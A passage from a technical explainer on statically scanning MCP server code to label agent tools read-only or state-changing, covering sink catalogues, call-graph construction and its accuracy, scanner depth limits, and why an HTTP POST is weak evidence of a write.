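The sink is `send_message`, but it is called on `server`, a local variable that could have any name. To find the call's full name, the scan has to trace `server` back to `smtplib.SMTP` on the line above. This is feasible because both lines are in the same function body. The trace fails if the program creates the mail connection elsewhere and passes it in.

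Most services offer their own libraries, each with its own method names. Amazon's mail service has `send_email()`, SendGrid has `send()`, and Google's library for Gmail has `service.users().messages().send(...).execute()`. A scanner that looked only at the last call, `.execute()`, could mistake it for SQL. A catalogue of mail sinks therefore has to cover each vendor separately, and it misses any vendor that nobody has added.

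Adding every method called `send()` would cover more vendors but produce many false positives. In Express, a JavaScript web framework, `res.send(page)` returns a reply to whoever made the request. In Python, `generator.send(value)` resumes a paused function and doesn't leave the process.

Even a longer name can be ambiguous. `client.messages.create()` sends a text message if `client` comes from Twilio, a messaging company, but requests an answer from a language model if it comes from Anthropic. The TypeScript version of diplomat-agent resolves this by checking which package the file imports, though that would not resolve the ambiguity in a file that imports both.

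### A server with four tools

Here is a small server for a shop:

```python
from mcp.server import MCPServer
import httpx
import accounts

mcp = MCPServer("Shop")
API = "https://api.shop.example"

@mcp.tool()
def export_report(month: str, text: str) -> str:
    """Save a sales report as a file."""
    with open(f"reports/{month}.txt", "w") as f:
        f.write(text)
    return "Saved"

@mcp.tool()
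def close_account(account_id: int) -> str:
    """Close a customer's account."""
    accounts.close(account_id)
    return "Closed"

@mcp.tool()
def search_orders(text: str) -> list:
    """Find orders that mention some text."""
    return httpx.post(f"{API}/orders/search", json={"text": text}).json()

@mcp.tool()
def get_invoice(number: str) -> dict:
    """Return one invoice."""
    return httpx.get(f"{API}/invoices/{number}").json()
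```

The `accounts` module is a second file in the same project:

```python
from shop_db import db

def close(account_id):
    _delete_row("accounts", account_id)

def _delete_row(table, row_id):
    db.execute(f"DELETE FROM {table} WHERE id = ?", (row_id,))
```

Suppose that the catalogue contains the sinks in the table above, SQL deletions, and HTTP POST requests as writes. The search endpoint only looks up orders and changes nothing. A body-only scan then gives these results:

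| Tool | Match in the body | Label from the scan | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `export_report` | `open()` with mode `"w"` | State-changing | State-changing |
| `close_account` | None | Read-only | State-changing |
| `search_orders` | `httpx.post()` | State-changing | Read-only |
| `get_invoice` | None | Read-only | Read-only |

The scan classifies `export_report` and `get_invoice` correctly. It labels `close_account` as read-only although the tool deletes a row, and it flags `search_orders` as a write although the tool only searches. One of the two tools it flags changes state, so precision is 50%, and it flags one of the two tools that change state, so recall is also 50%.

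Adding `close()` to the catalogue would be a poor fix, because programs routinely call `close()` on files and network connections, and the new entry would flag all of those calls.

### What real scanners list and report

The published scanners described here report either capabilities (things the code can do) or sinks that have no guard (a check such as a confirmation step or an authorisation test). None has a read-only label as its main output.

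| Scanner | Bodies it analyses | Catalogue | What a finding means |
|---|---|---|---|
| diplomat-agent 0.5 | Python | 40+ patterns in 8 categories | A call with side effects, and which guards it lacks |
| diplomat-agent-ts | TypeScript | 40+ patterns in 12 categories | The same |
| reachscan | Python | 7 capability classes | A capability, with file and line |
| kiff-scan | Python | Consequences such as data loss or money movement | A consequential call that the model can influence, with no recognised decision before it |

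diplomat-agent looks for eight categories of calls: database writes, database deletes, HTTP writes, payments, email and messaging, agent invocations, destructive commands, and publishing or uploading. When a function contains such a call, the tool checks for guards such as input validation, rate limits and confirmation steps, and reports the function as guarded, partially guarded or unguarded. The TypeScript version, diplomat-agent-ts, adds categories such as file deletion and calls to language models.

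*reachscan* has classes for executing commands, reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, reading secrets, running dynamic code, and autonomy. It also reports whether the model can trigger each capability through a tool. It doesn't look for guards. For TypeScript and JavaScript, it lists the tools but doesn't analyse what their functions do.

kiff-scan groups its sinks by consequence, including data loss, the shutdown of machines, deployments, changes to credentials, money movement and shell execution. It then looks for a decision, such as a call to `authorize()`, that comes before the sink. It recognises about 30 such names without any configuration. A function called `authorize()` that always returns true would satisfy it, because it recognises guards by name and not by what they do.

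Anyone who wants read-only labels from these reports has to derive them from the list of side effects, not from the verdict on guards, because a guarded write is still a write. In diplomat-agent's own sample report, the function `update_order` counts as guarded but would still need the state-changing label.

The catalogues also have gaps for this purpose. diplomat-agent's advertised categories don't include ordinary file writes, so `export_report` might not appear in its results. reachscan has a class for file writes but none for databases. Its network class also covers fetching data, so a host could not use that class as a sign of a write. A sample report marks a weather lookup's `client.get` as a high-risk case of sending, so reachscan would presumably report `get_invoice` too.

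Some differences between scanners are deliberate, such as how they treat calls to other agents. diplomat-agent counts `agent.execute()` as a side effect, while kiff-scan treats `agent.run()` as delegation and ignores it. diplomat-agent's choice is safer for labeling tools read-only, because the other agent may have tools that write.

kiff-scan comes closest to checking the labels that developers declare. It has a separate section for tools that set `readOnlyHint=True` but call something destructive, with the example of a tool named `inspect_table` that calls `delete_table()`. A name that begins with `get_` or `list_` can stop it from flagging a tool on its name or description alone, but not if the code contains an actual deletion. This order of evidence is sensible, since the name and the annotation are the developer's claims and the call is what runs.

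### Why use a body-only scan

Several of these scanners now follow some calls into helper functions. Others, including mcp-scan in its fast mode and the data-flow check in Agent Audit, stay within one function. Scanners that follow calls still need the body-only step to recognise sinks in each function they reach.

Speed is one reason to examine only the calls in a function's own body. Guarnelli reports scan times of two to three seconds for a Python repository of 1,000 files, and about nine seconds for 7,874 files with the TypeScript version. Version 0.2 of diplomat-agent, which did not follow calls across files, took about one second on CrewAI, an agent framework. Version 0.5 follows some helpers and takes about 38 seconds on the same project, though other changes to the scanner and the project may account for part of the increase. According to mcp-scan's documentation, its deep mode is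 10 to 100 times slower than its fast mode. The stated times for CodeQL, a heavier analysis system that mcp-scan also supports, are 1 to 10 minutes to prepare a database of the code and another 5 to 30 minutes to analyse it.

A body-only scan also works on the text of the files, so nobody has to install the project's dependencies, compile anything or supply credentials. This is most useful for a server from a stranger, because installing or importing a package can run its code. kiff-scan's tests include a file that would leave a trace if the scanner imported it.

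Findings that point to a line are easy to check. On an AWS server for managing user accounts and permissions, kiff-scan reports `delete_user()` at line 431 of `server.py` and lists its call to `delete_access_key()` as the reason. A reviewer can open the file and confirm or reject the finding within a minute. In diplomat-agent, a developer can record the result in the code with a `# checked:ok` comment and save the full list of findings as a file in the project. If someone later adds a tool that deletes data, the new entry in that file shows up when colleagues review the change.

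Classifying a tool by the calls in its own body works only if the sink is there, and often it isn't. *Unsafe by Flow* reports that in MCP servers, the path from a tool's input to a dangerous call is rarely short and local.

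## Effects reached through other functions

The sink is often missing from a tool's body because the tool is a wrapper, a short function that passes its arguments to code elsewhere. Servers often give an agent access to an application that already has functions for closing accounts or sending invoices. Those functions contain the checks and error handling, so the developer calls them instead of duplicating them. The tool function adds only the name, description and parameter list that the model needs.

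The documentation for *kiff-scan* has an example, which comes down to this:

```python
@tool
def handle_request(target: str):
    return _perform(target)

def _perform(target):
    rds.delete_db_instance(DBInstanceIdentifier=target)
```

The last line uses Amazon's Python library to delete a database server. A body-only scan of `handle_request` finds only a call to `_perform`. No catalogue lists `_perform`, so the scan labels the tool read-only. The tool's name doesn't indicate a deletion, and its docstring mentions only an "operations request". kiff-scan follows the call into `_perform`, finds the deletion and prints the chain of calls as evidence.

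### From close_account to a deleted row

The `close_account` tool in the shop server is also a wrapper, but its helpers are in a second file. A scanner that follows calls can resolve it in five steps:

1. The body of `close_account` has one call, `accounts.close(account_id)`. The line `import accounts` shows that `accounts` is a module.
2. The scanner looks for the module and finds `accounts.py` in the project.
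3. In that file, `close` calls `_delete_row("accounts", account_id)`, a function in the same file.
4. `_delete_row` calls `db.execute()` with a string that starts with `DELETE FROM`, which the catalogue lists as a deletion.
5. The scanner carries the finding back up. `_delete_row` deletes, so `close` can delete, and so can `close_account`.

The tool's label changes from read-only to state-changing. The scanner could also substitute the argument `"accounts"` for `table` and report which table loses a row. The tool is destructive on Kovalenko and Redchych's four-way scale if nobody can restore the row, but these two files don't show whether anyone can.

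The other three tools keep their labels. The scan now flags three tools, two of them correctly, so precision rises from 50% to 67% and recall from 50% to 100%. The remaining error is `search_orders`, which following calls can't fix because the POST request is in the tool's own body.

### The effect summary

Several tools may share a helper, so it makes sense to analyse each function once and keep the result. An effect summary is the set of effects that a function can have, including those of every function it may reach. If S(*f*) is the set of sinks in the body of *f*, the summary is

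E(*f*) = S(*f*) ∪ E(*g*₁) ∪ … ∪ E(*g*ₙ)

where *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the functions that *f* may call. The scanner labels a tool read-only if its summary is empty.

The definition is circular when functions call each other, as `clean_folder` and `clean_entry` do here:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def tidy_notes() -> str:
    """Tidy the notes folder."""
    clean_folder(Path("notes"))
    return "Done"

def clean_folder(folder):
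    for entry in folder.iterdir():
        clean_entry(entry)
    (folder / "index.txt").write_text("Tidied")

def clean_entry(entry):
    if entry.is_dir():
        clean_folder(entry)
    elif entry.suffix == ".tmp":
        discard(entry)

def discard(entry):
    entry.unlink()
```

The scanner starts with the sinks in each function's own body. It then applies the rule to all four functions, using the sets from the previous round, and repeats this until the sets stop changing.

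| Round | `tidy_notes` | `clean_folder` | `clean_entry` | `discard` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | write | none | delete |
| 1 | write | write | write, delete | delete |
| 2 | write | write, delete | write, delete | delete |
| 3 | write, delete | write, delete | write, delete | delete |
| 4 | write, delete | write, delete | write, delete | delete |

Round 4 adds no effects, so the scanner stops. It always stops because rounds never remove effects, and the number of functions and kinds of effect is finite. Four functions and two kinds of effect allow at most eight additions.

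After *k* rounds, a function's summary contains exactly the sinks it can reach in *k* calls or fewer. Stopping after two rounds would omit the deletion from the summary for `tidy_notes`, because `discard` is three calls away.

### How a call graph is built

To apply the rule, the scanner has to know which functions each function may call. For `clean_entry(entry)` it only has to look up the name. Python also lets programs store functions in variables and pass them as arguments, and then the name in the call may not belong to any function:

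```python
def apply(action, path):
    action(path)

@mcp.tool()
def drop_note(title: str) -> str:
    """Drop one note."""
    apply(discard, Path("notes", title))
    return "Done"
```

The body of `apply` calls `action`, which is a parameter. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely studied way to find out what it stands for. The program, also called PyCG, first builds an assignment graph, which records what each variable, parameter and return value may hold. The call in `drop_note` adds an arrow from `action` to `discard`. One arrow can reveal another, so PyCG goes through the code repeatedly until it finds no new ones. It then visits every call, follows the arrows from the called name and adds each function it finds to the call graph. PyCG finds that `apply` may call `discard`, so the summaries of both `apply` and `drop_note` include a deletion.

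PyCG's simplifications suit a worst-case label. It ignores conditions, for example, so it counts the calls in both branches of an `if`. It also analyses each function once for all its callers, which can produce false positives. If a second tool called `apply(show, path)` to display a note, the summary of `apply` would still include the deletion, so the scanner would flag the second tool too.

### Where call graphs go wrong

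A call graph can lack calls that happen and contain calls that never do. These constructs cause much of the trouble in Python:

| Construct | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Method on an object of unknown type | `store.remove(note)`, where `store` is a parameter | The scanner finds no target, or links the call to every method named `remove` |
| Callback | `HANDLERS[name](note)` | The function to call is a value in a dictionary |
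| Decorator | `@audited` above a tool | The decorator can replace the tool with a wrapper that does more |
| Inheritance | `self.save()` in a base class | A subclass may have its own `save` |
| Implicit call | `with transaction():` | Python calls `__enter__` and `__exit__`, whose names don't appear |
| Installed package | `crm.sync(contact)` | The scanner may not have the package's source |

When a function's source is unavailable, PyCG records the call to that function but not the calls it makes. An effect scanner built on PyCG would therefore treat `crm.sync` as harmless unless the scanner's catalogue listed that call. PyCG also ignores the effects of `getattr`, a form of reflection (looking up code by a name computed at run time).

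Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, show that a few calls missing from a call graph can make many functions look unreachable. They used Joern, a code-analysis platform, to build call graphs of two command-line programs, listed the functions that the graphs showed as unreachable, and then ran the programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 listed functions ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains, 19 of 24 did.

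In asciinema, a few missing calls accounted for a large share of the unreachable functions. The program stores the class for the user's chosen subcommand in `args.cmd`, creates an object with `args.cmd(...)` and calls its `execute()` method. Joern did not link these calls. Adding three missing edges (the arrows of a call graph) restored the path to playback and recording and made 27 of the functions reachable. Adding a fourth edge, for a function used as a parameter's default value, made another 23 reachable.

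Static analysis can also miss calls to handlers that an MCP server looks up in a dictionary. In a small test by Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, Joern missed a call of the form `table['h']()`. If a scanner starts from the shared function that receives all tool calls, missing one such lookup means missing every effect of every tool called through it.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose the two programs partly because Joern's graphs disagreed with call graphs that other researchers had made by hand, so the error rates don't carry over to Python code in general. But some of the missed code would matter to an effect scanner. A security scanner raised five alerts in asciinema functions labelled "unreachable", but all five functions ran. One of them sends uploads over HTTP, and another runs the command the user wants to record.

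An incomplete graph is also hard to detect from the code around a function. The researchers tried a rule that changes "unreachable" to "unknown" based on signs such as a private name or few known calls in the same file. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema but none of the five with security alerts.

### How complete Python call graphs are

In 2021, Salis and colleagues reported average precision of about 99.2% and recall of about 69.9% for the call graphs that PyCG builds. Precision is the share of reported calls that are real, and recall is the share of real calls that the graph contains. An effect scanner that used such a graph would rarely report a false path to a write but could miss many real ones. If each call independently had a 70% chance of being in the graph, the graph would contain every call in a three-call chain about 34% of the time. This is only a rough guide,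 because real gaps aren't independent.

Even that recall may be too high, because it was measured against call graphs made by hand. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski checked two of those graphs against calls recorded at run time. For Sublist3r, the handmade graph omitted 21 of 87 direct calls, all to methods that a subclass overrides. For asciinema, it omitted 34 of 145, though some were implicit calls that the benchmark may not have been meant to include.

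Researchers have since built several alternatives. *NoCFG* (2021) describes a program of the same name and compares its results with calls recorded while projects' tests ran. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) presents JARVIS, which takes the order of statements into account and can start its analysis from an application's own functions. *CPyGraph* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses bytecode, the lower-level instructions that Python compiles source into, where implicit calls such as `__enter__` are easier to see.

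| Program | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG | Five small packages, handmade graphs | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| NoCFG | Five projects, calls recorded during tests | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| JARVIS | Six applications, their own code only | Similar to PyCG's | 82% |
| JARVIS | The same six with their installed packages | 35% | 60% |
| CPyGraph | Small programs written for the purpose | 98.9% | 100% |

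The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different programs and different definitions of a correct answer. The fourth row is the most relevant to a scanner meant to follow every call. Its result looks bad partly because the measure is stricter and compares whole chains of calls from the application's entry functions. One false call early in a chain makes every later call in it count as false. PyCG's precision on the same test was 19%. False calls also compound in effect summaries, where one can add the effects of every function reached through it.

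CPyGraph's perfect recall was measured on short programs that each exercise a few language features. On PyCG's older set of 112 such programs, it matches PyCG, missing no calls in 103 of them. Chen and Li also ran it on 2,500 real packages, finishing on 2,462, but that test measured efficiency rather than accuracy. So there is no good evidence yet that call graphs for large Python projects are nearly complete.

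Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a comparison on 39 projects in which PyCG's call graphs contained only 49% of the calls observed at run time. This low recall is less of a problem for an effect scanner than it sounds, because most of the missing calls were on built-in types such as lists. The scanner can do without most of those, since appending to a list changes only the program's memory.

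### Depth limits

Many scanners avoid building a full call graph and follow calls for only a few steps. Each limit leaves some chains out:

| Scanner | What it follows | A chain it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Noir | One step | `close_account` → `close` → `_delete_row` |
| diplomat-agent 0.5 | Top-level functions in the same package, two steps | `tidy_notes` → `clean_folder` → `clean_entry` → `discard` |
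| kiff-scan | Functions in the same file, four steps | `close_account` → `accounts.close`, in another file |
| Yao and colleagues' scanner | Helpers up to three levels down, to find confirmation steps | `purge` → `run` → `check` → `guard` → `ask_user` |

The first row is from *Callee Coverage*, a documentation page for the web application scanner OWASP Noir. Noir lists only the functions that a request handler calls directly.

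Whether *diplomat-agent* detects an effect depends on the kind of function that contains it, as well as how many calls away it is. It doesn't resolve class methods, so it can miss a deletion just one call away in a tool whose only line is `AccountStore().close(account_id)`.

kiff-scan allows more steps but stops at the edge of the file. Its developers labelled 17 findings in ten public repositories, and the scanner missed six of them, all because the destructive call was in another module. One was a tool in Amazon's server for managing containers that deletes a stack (a group of cloud resources) through a helper file. In that test, the file boundary caused every miss and the four-step limit caused none.

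The scanner that Yao and colleagues used enters helpers only to check whether a tool asks for confirmation and never searches them for sinks, so a tool such as `handle_request` could pass unflagged whatever the depth limit. If a tool's confirmation prompt were four levels down, as in the table, the scanner would provisionally record that tool as having no confirmation step.

General-purpose code scanners also have limits. According to Semgrep's *Perform cross-file analysis*, the free edition of Semgrep looks at one function at a time. The commercial edition follows calls between functions by default and can also follow them between files, though this makes scans slower. Semgrep says the cross-file option doesn't track a JavaScript function that the developer defines first and assigns to `module.exports` later.

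The effect summary handles recursion, so recursion does not require a depth limit. Analysis time used to be a good reason for one. In the JARVIS study, PyCG ran for more than 24 hours on four of the six applications and crashed on the other two when it had to analyse them together with their installed packages until its results stopped changing. JARVIS analysed the same code on a laptop in about eight seconds on average, because it started from the application's own functions. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for a short limit than it was, but the 35% precision is still a good reason not to enter every package.

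### Effect labels on library functions

Another way to limit the search is to stop at library functions whose effects are already recorded. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype based on this principle, built at Brown University for servers written in Rust.

Some analyses attach effect labels to the library functions that programs normally use for files and networks. In Rust, `std::fs::write` gets the label "file system write" and `std::net::TcpStream::write` gets "network write". Labelling the operating system's `write` operation would be simpler but less informative, because programs use it for files, network connections and messages to other processes. If a tool calls such a low-level operation directly, the analysis should either reject the tool or give it a very broad effect.

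The prototype then uses Paralegal, an existing analysis engine for Rust, to build a dataflow graph of the tool's code. The graph shows how values move between operations, including through function calls. Starting from the tool's entry point, the prototype searches the graph for labelled functions. It then produces a synopsis, a short list of the tool's effects and the inputs that flow into them.

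Their main example is `write_file`, a tool from a real MCP server for programming assistants. Its description mentions only writing content to a file. The researchers added a line that sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service, and left the description as it was. The synopsis has three entries:

| Input | Effect |
|---|---|
| `path` | File system write |
| `content` | File system write |
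| `content` | Network write |

The third entry shows the undisclosed call. A scan of only the tool's own body would find the file write and correctly label the tool state-changing, but it could miss the network effect, which happens inside the metrics code. A host that had the synopsis could refuse `write_file` while the user works on confidential code. Another of the server's tools only draws up a plan and has an empty synopsis, so the host could let it run under any policy.

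The synopsis is coarse, though. The tool sends only the size of the content off the machine, but the entry would look the same if it sent the whole text. The synopsis also doesn't show which folder a write affects, and Adam and colleagues add sandboxes for that purpose. The analysis doesn't cover shell commands, databases or web services. To recognise the deletion in `close_account`, it would need something like the SQL rules of a sink catalogue.

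This is early evidence from one server and three scenarios, and the researchers planted the metrics call themselves. Adam and colleagues expect the method to work less well in Python and JavaScript. Finding every effect is much harder in those languages, so an analysis that tries to miss none would reject more harmless calls.

### Harmless tools that reach a write

The better a scanner is at following calls, the more incidental writes it finds. Suppose that `get_invoice` and the shop's other lookups all use this helper:

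```python
def fetch(path):
    log.write_text(log.read_text() + path + "\n")
    return httpx.get(f"{API}{path}").json()
```

The first line adds an entry to a log file, so the effect summary of every lookup includes a write. In the practical sense of "state-changing", which ignores logs and caches, these tools are still read-only. If a server has 20 tools that all use a helper like this, and only 5 of them change state in that sense, the scanner flags all 20 and its precision is 25%.

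A shared helper for database queries can lead the analysis to classify a read-only tool as one that changes state. If `count_orders` and `delete_orders` both pass their SQL to `run_query(sql)`, a single summary for `run_query` has to include deletion, so the analysis attributes deletion to `count_orders` as well.

### Remedies and their costs

For logs and caches, ignoring a particular effect, such as adding a line to a local log file, is safer than ignoring a whole function. A list of functions to ignore works as long as those functions do what their names suggest. The metrics call in `write_file` looks much like logging, so a rule that ignored all such calls would hide the one effect that the synopsis was useful for. A project can also configure Python's standard `logging` module to send log messages by email. To ignore only particular effects, however, the scanner has to work out which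 file the code writes to, and it can't always do so.

The scanner can summarise `run_query` as "runs the SQL in `sql`" and substitute the actual text at each call, so it classifies `count_orders` as a read and `delete_orders` as a deletion. More generally, it can analyse a function separately for different callers, which would also fix the false positive with `apply`. This takes more time and helps only if the caller's argument is visible in the code. The gain may be modest. When Chen and Li enabled all such distinctions in CPyGraph, precision across its five kinds of analysis rose from 91.4% to 95.0%, while recall stayed at 100%.

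Effect labels on library functions let the scanner skip the code inside packages, where call graphs are least precise, but somebody has to write the labels and keep them up to date. *PyFlow* (2026), a program that traces data through Python code, depends on similar descriptions of library code. It missed 17 of 120 planted vulnerabilities, and incomplete descriptions were one of the two causes.

A scanner can miss fewer effects by including calls it isn't sure about, for instance by linking `store.remove(note)` to every method named `remove`. As *NoCFG* points out, a graph in which every function calls every other has no missing calls. But that graph would be useless for labelling, since the scanner would label every tool state-changing if there were a single sink anywhere in the project.

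Developers could instead write tools in a form that makes effects explicit. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, a tool can reach files or the network only through special interfaces, and its declared footprint lists the ones it uses, so a scanner doesn't have to infer where a call leads. However, the tools must be written in Lean, a programming language best known for checking mathematical proofs, so this approach doesn't help with the thousands of existing servers in Python and TypeScript.

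A scanner for those servers could build two call graphs, one with only the calls it is sure of and one with every plausible call. It would label a tool state-changing if the tool reaches a sink in the first graph, and read-only if it reaches none in the second. It would send the remaining tools to a reviewer, along with the chain of calls that might reach a sink. The number of tools left for review depends on the project, and could be most of them in a project that sends everything through shared helpers.

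## Why an HTTP POST does not show a write

The false positive on `search_orders` occurs because the catalogue lists every HTTP POST request as a write. Many POST requests do write, but many in widely used web services only search, as the one in `search_orders` does.

### What the method tells a scanner

An HTTP request has a URL, a method such as GET or POST, and often a body that holds data. The current HTTP standard, RFC 9110, defines each method by what the client asks the server to do.

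| Method | What the client asks for | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| GET | Send the current content at this URL | Yes |
| PUT | Create or replace the content at this URL | No |
| DELETE | Remove what is at this URL | No |
| POST | Process the body in whatever way this URL defines | Depends on the URL |

A safe method is one that asks for no change. PUT and DELETE ask for one, so they are good evidence of a write. What a POST does depends on the server. The standard's examples include posting a message to a bulletin board, but also passing form data to a process that may only return an answer. The standard also allows a client to repeat a POST automatically if the request is known to be safe at that URL, which implies that some POSTs write nothing.

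Inferring a write from a POST therefore relies on how people usually design web services. MDN's *HTTP request methods* describes POST as "often causing a change in state or side effects on the server", but how often it does so depends on the service.

RFC 9110 also recommends that browsers and similar clients make users aware of an unsafe action before requesting it, much as a host's confirmation dialog does. The method may be the only evidence available to a browser, but a scanner has the tool's source code and can usually find more.

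### Reads that use POST

Elasticsearch is a search engine that many companies run on their own data. Elastic's *Run a search* lists the same search under both GET and POST, and both require only the `read` privilege. A scanner that counts POST as a write would label two identical search tools differently if one developer used GET and the other used POST. In Elastic's list of document operations, POST covers reads such as "Get multiple documents" as well as writes such as "Delete documents" and "Update documents".

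Notion, a service for notes and databases, also uses POST for reads. Notion's *Query a data source* describes a POST request that returns the pages matching a filter and requires the capability to read content. Notion's general search uses POST too. Pipedream, a company that offers ready-made actions for agents, correctly labels its Notion search "Read only" in *Search*.

GraphQL, a query language for web services, has a clear distinction between reading and writing, but the HTTP method doesn't show it. A GraphQL query reads and a mutation writes. These two requests differ only in the body:

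```
POST /graphql    {"query": "query { order(id: 7) { total } }"}
POST /graphql    {"query": "mutation { cancelOrder(id: 7) { ok } }"}
```

GraphQL's specification for HTTP requires servers to accept POST and makes GET optional. GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP* allows clients to use GET only for queries. A developer who wants code that works with every GraphQL server therefore sends both queries and mutations by POST. Some servers do support GET, such as the Apollo Router, which passes GraphQL requests on to other services. It accepts all operations by POST and queries by GET as well, according to Apollo GraphQL's *Operation Request Format*.

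Requests to language models usually use POST too, because the prompt goes in the body. So do requests to embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that programs can compare meanings. These calls don't change the user's data, but they may cost money and they send the text to another company. Whether that counts as changing state depends on the labelling guide's rules for charges and private data, which apply equally to GET requests.

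### Forwarding an MCP call

JSON-RPC puts the name of the function to run in the request body, so the HTTP method doesn't show what the function does. For example, an MCP client that connects to a remote server over HTTP sends every message as a POST, including `tools/list`, which only asks for the tool definitions.

This causes a problem for tools that forward calls to another MCP server. Here is one, with the request headers left out:

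```python
@mcp.tool()
def shared_note(title: str) -> dict:
    """Return one note from the team's server."""
    return httpx.post(TEAM_SERVER, json={
        "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
        "params": {"name": "read_note", "arguments": {"title": title}},
    }).json()
```

A scanner that counts POST as a write flags `shared_note`, although the tool only reads a note. If the developer replaced `read_note` with `delete_note`, the tool would delete notes and the scanner would report the same finding. To tell the two versions apart, the scanner has to read the forwarded tool name and find out what that tool does on the other server.

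If the model could choose the forwarded name, it could call anything on the team's server, so flagging the tool would be correct under the worst-case rule.

### Why developers use POST for reads

A GET request normally carries its query in the URL, as in `GET /feed?q=foo&limit=10`. That works well for short queries. The IETF, which publishes the HTTP standards, lists several problems with longer ones:

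- **Length.** A request can pass through many systems, each with its own limit on URL length. The HTTP standard recommends supporting at least 8,000 bytes, but a developer often can't find out the actual limit in advance.
- **Encoding.** Some data is awkward to write as part of a URL. Notion's filters, for example, can nest groups of "and" and "or" conditions, with up to 100 entries in a group. Elasticsearch accepts a short text query in the URL, but its full query language only works in the body.
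- **Privacy.** Systems are more likely to log a URL than a body, and URLs also end up in bookmarks. A clinic may not want its patients' names in either.

GraphQL and JSON-RPC services have another reason to use POST for reads. They handle every operation at one URL, and POST works for all of them, so the client needs only one way of sending requests.

In separate advice to developers, the IETF suggests considering POST when a query doesn't fit well in a URL, and supporting GET alongside it because results fetched by POST are harder to cache and link to. Using POST for a read is therefore often reasonable, and there is no reason to expect developers to stop doing so.

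### Writes with no POST in the code

Looking for POST also misses writes, because some services change state in response to a GET. RFC 9110 gives the example of a web address ending in `page?do=delete`, and requires the page's owner to block the deletion when the request is a GET. Otherwise a search engine's crawler could delete content by following links.

The web framework Responder had a flaw that let its GraphQL component run mutations sent by GET. An attacker could put a URL containing a mutation into an image tag, and the browser of anyone who opened the page would send the request with that person's cookies. The fix rejects mutations sent by GET and tells the client to use POST.

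GET is still better evidence of a read than POST is of a write. The HTTP standard allows a POST that only reads, but a GET that writes violates it. A GET that writes also causes problems that a read-only POST doesn't, and its developer is likely to notice them. Clients retry failed GET requests and crawlers follow links, and both can trigger unintended writes.

The method may also be missing from the tool's code, as in this helper:

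```python
def call_api(method, path, body=None):
    return httpx.request(method, f"{API}{path}", json=body).json()
```

If a tool calls `call_api("DELETE", "/orders/7")`, the scanner can substitute the argument and find the deletion, but not when the program loads the method from a table at runtime. An MCP tool for Notion's search, listed in the Glama directory, works roughly this way. A single handler looks up the operation by the tool's name and sends the request through a general HTTP client. The tool is called `API-post-search`, so a scanner that treats "post" in a name as a sign of publishing would wrongly flag this search for its name as well as its HTTP method.

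Vendors' software development kits (SDKs) hide the HTTP request from the tool's code. A tool can query Notion with `notion.dataSources.query(...)`, and Elastic's *Search API* shows `client.search(...)` in several programming languages. A scanner that looks only for POST would correctly label both calls read-only, but it would also give that label to `notion.pages.create(...)`, which adds a page.

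### How much a POST changes the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose that 100 tools make HTTP requests and 40 of them write. A literal POST appears in the code of 32 of the writers and 24 of the readers. A scanner that flags every literal POST then gets these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Only reads | 24 | 36 | 60 |
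| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The POST rule has a precision of 32/56, or 57%, and a recall of 32/40, or 80%. Flagging all 100 tools would have a precision of 40%, so the rule improves precision by 17 percentage points but misses eight tools that write. Those eight might use PUT or DELETE, call an SDK, or take the method from a variable.

In these numbers, 80% of writers and 40% of readers contain a POST. Finding one therefore doubles the odds that a tool writes, from 40:60 to 80:60. How likely a write then is depends heavily on how common writers were to begin with. Here are the results with the same two percentages and fewer writers:

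| Writers among 100 tools | Writers flagged | Readers flagged | Precision | Share of read-only labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 24 | 57% | 18% |
| 20 | 16 | 32 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 36 | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 4 | 38 | 10% | 2% |

Recall is 80% in every row. On a server that mostly offers lookups, as in the last row, about nine out of ten flags would be wrong even though the rule works as well as it does in the other rows. A precision figure for a POST rule is therefore of little use without the share of tools that write.

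### Better evidence about web requests

A scanner can find out more about a request from several places, none of which covers every case.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| URL path | `/orders/search` suggests a read | One path may serve every operation, as in GraphQL |
| OpenAPI description | A name and summary for each operation | Many services publish none, and it can be out of date |
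| GraphQL operation type | `query` or `mutation` in the text sent | The text may be in a variable or stored on the server |
| Catalogue of SDK methods | `notion.dataSources.query` only reads | Somebody has to add every method of every vendor |
| OAuth scope | What the service will allow | It may not appear in the code, and often covers all of a server's tools |

**URL paths** are the easiest to check, because the path is often next to the POST in the code. A scanner has to compare whole words and give priority to verbs that indicate a write. In Elasticsearch, a POST to a path ending in `_delete_by_query` deletes all documents that match a query, and a rule that accepted any path containing "query" would label that request a read. Even a plain `/search` could save the user's search terms to a profile.

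OpenAPI is a standard format for machine-readable descriptions of web services. A scanner can look up a request's method and path in such a description to get the operation's identifier and summary. OpenAPI has no standard field that marks an operation as read-only, so the scanner still has to infer that from the wording. In Notion's description, the query operation has the summary "Query a data source" but the identifier `post-database-query`, and a scanner could mistake the word "post" for a sign of a write.

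The GraphQL operation type is more reliable than the HTTP method because GraphQL separates queries from mutations. The scanner can parse the request's text if it is a constant in the code. If the text contains several operations, the scanner also has to check the separate request field that selects which one to run. A badly written server can still change something while answering a query.

An SDK catalogue records the effect of each SDK method, so the scanner doesn't need to know which HTTP method the library uses. Like a list of mail sinks, the catalogue has to be maintained. Libraries may also offer a general `request()` method that can call any operation, and the scanner needs the path and HTTP method to classify those calls.

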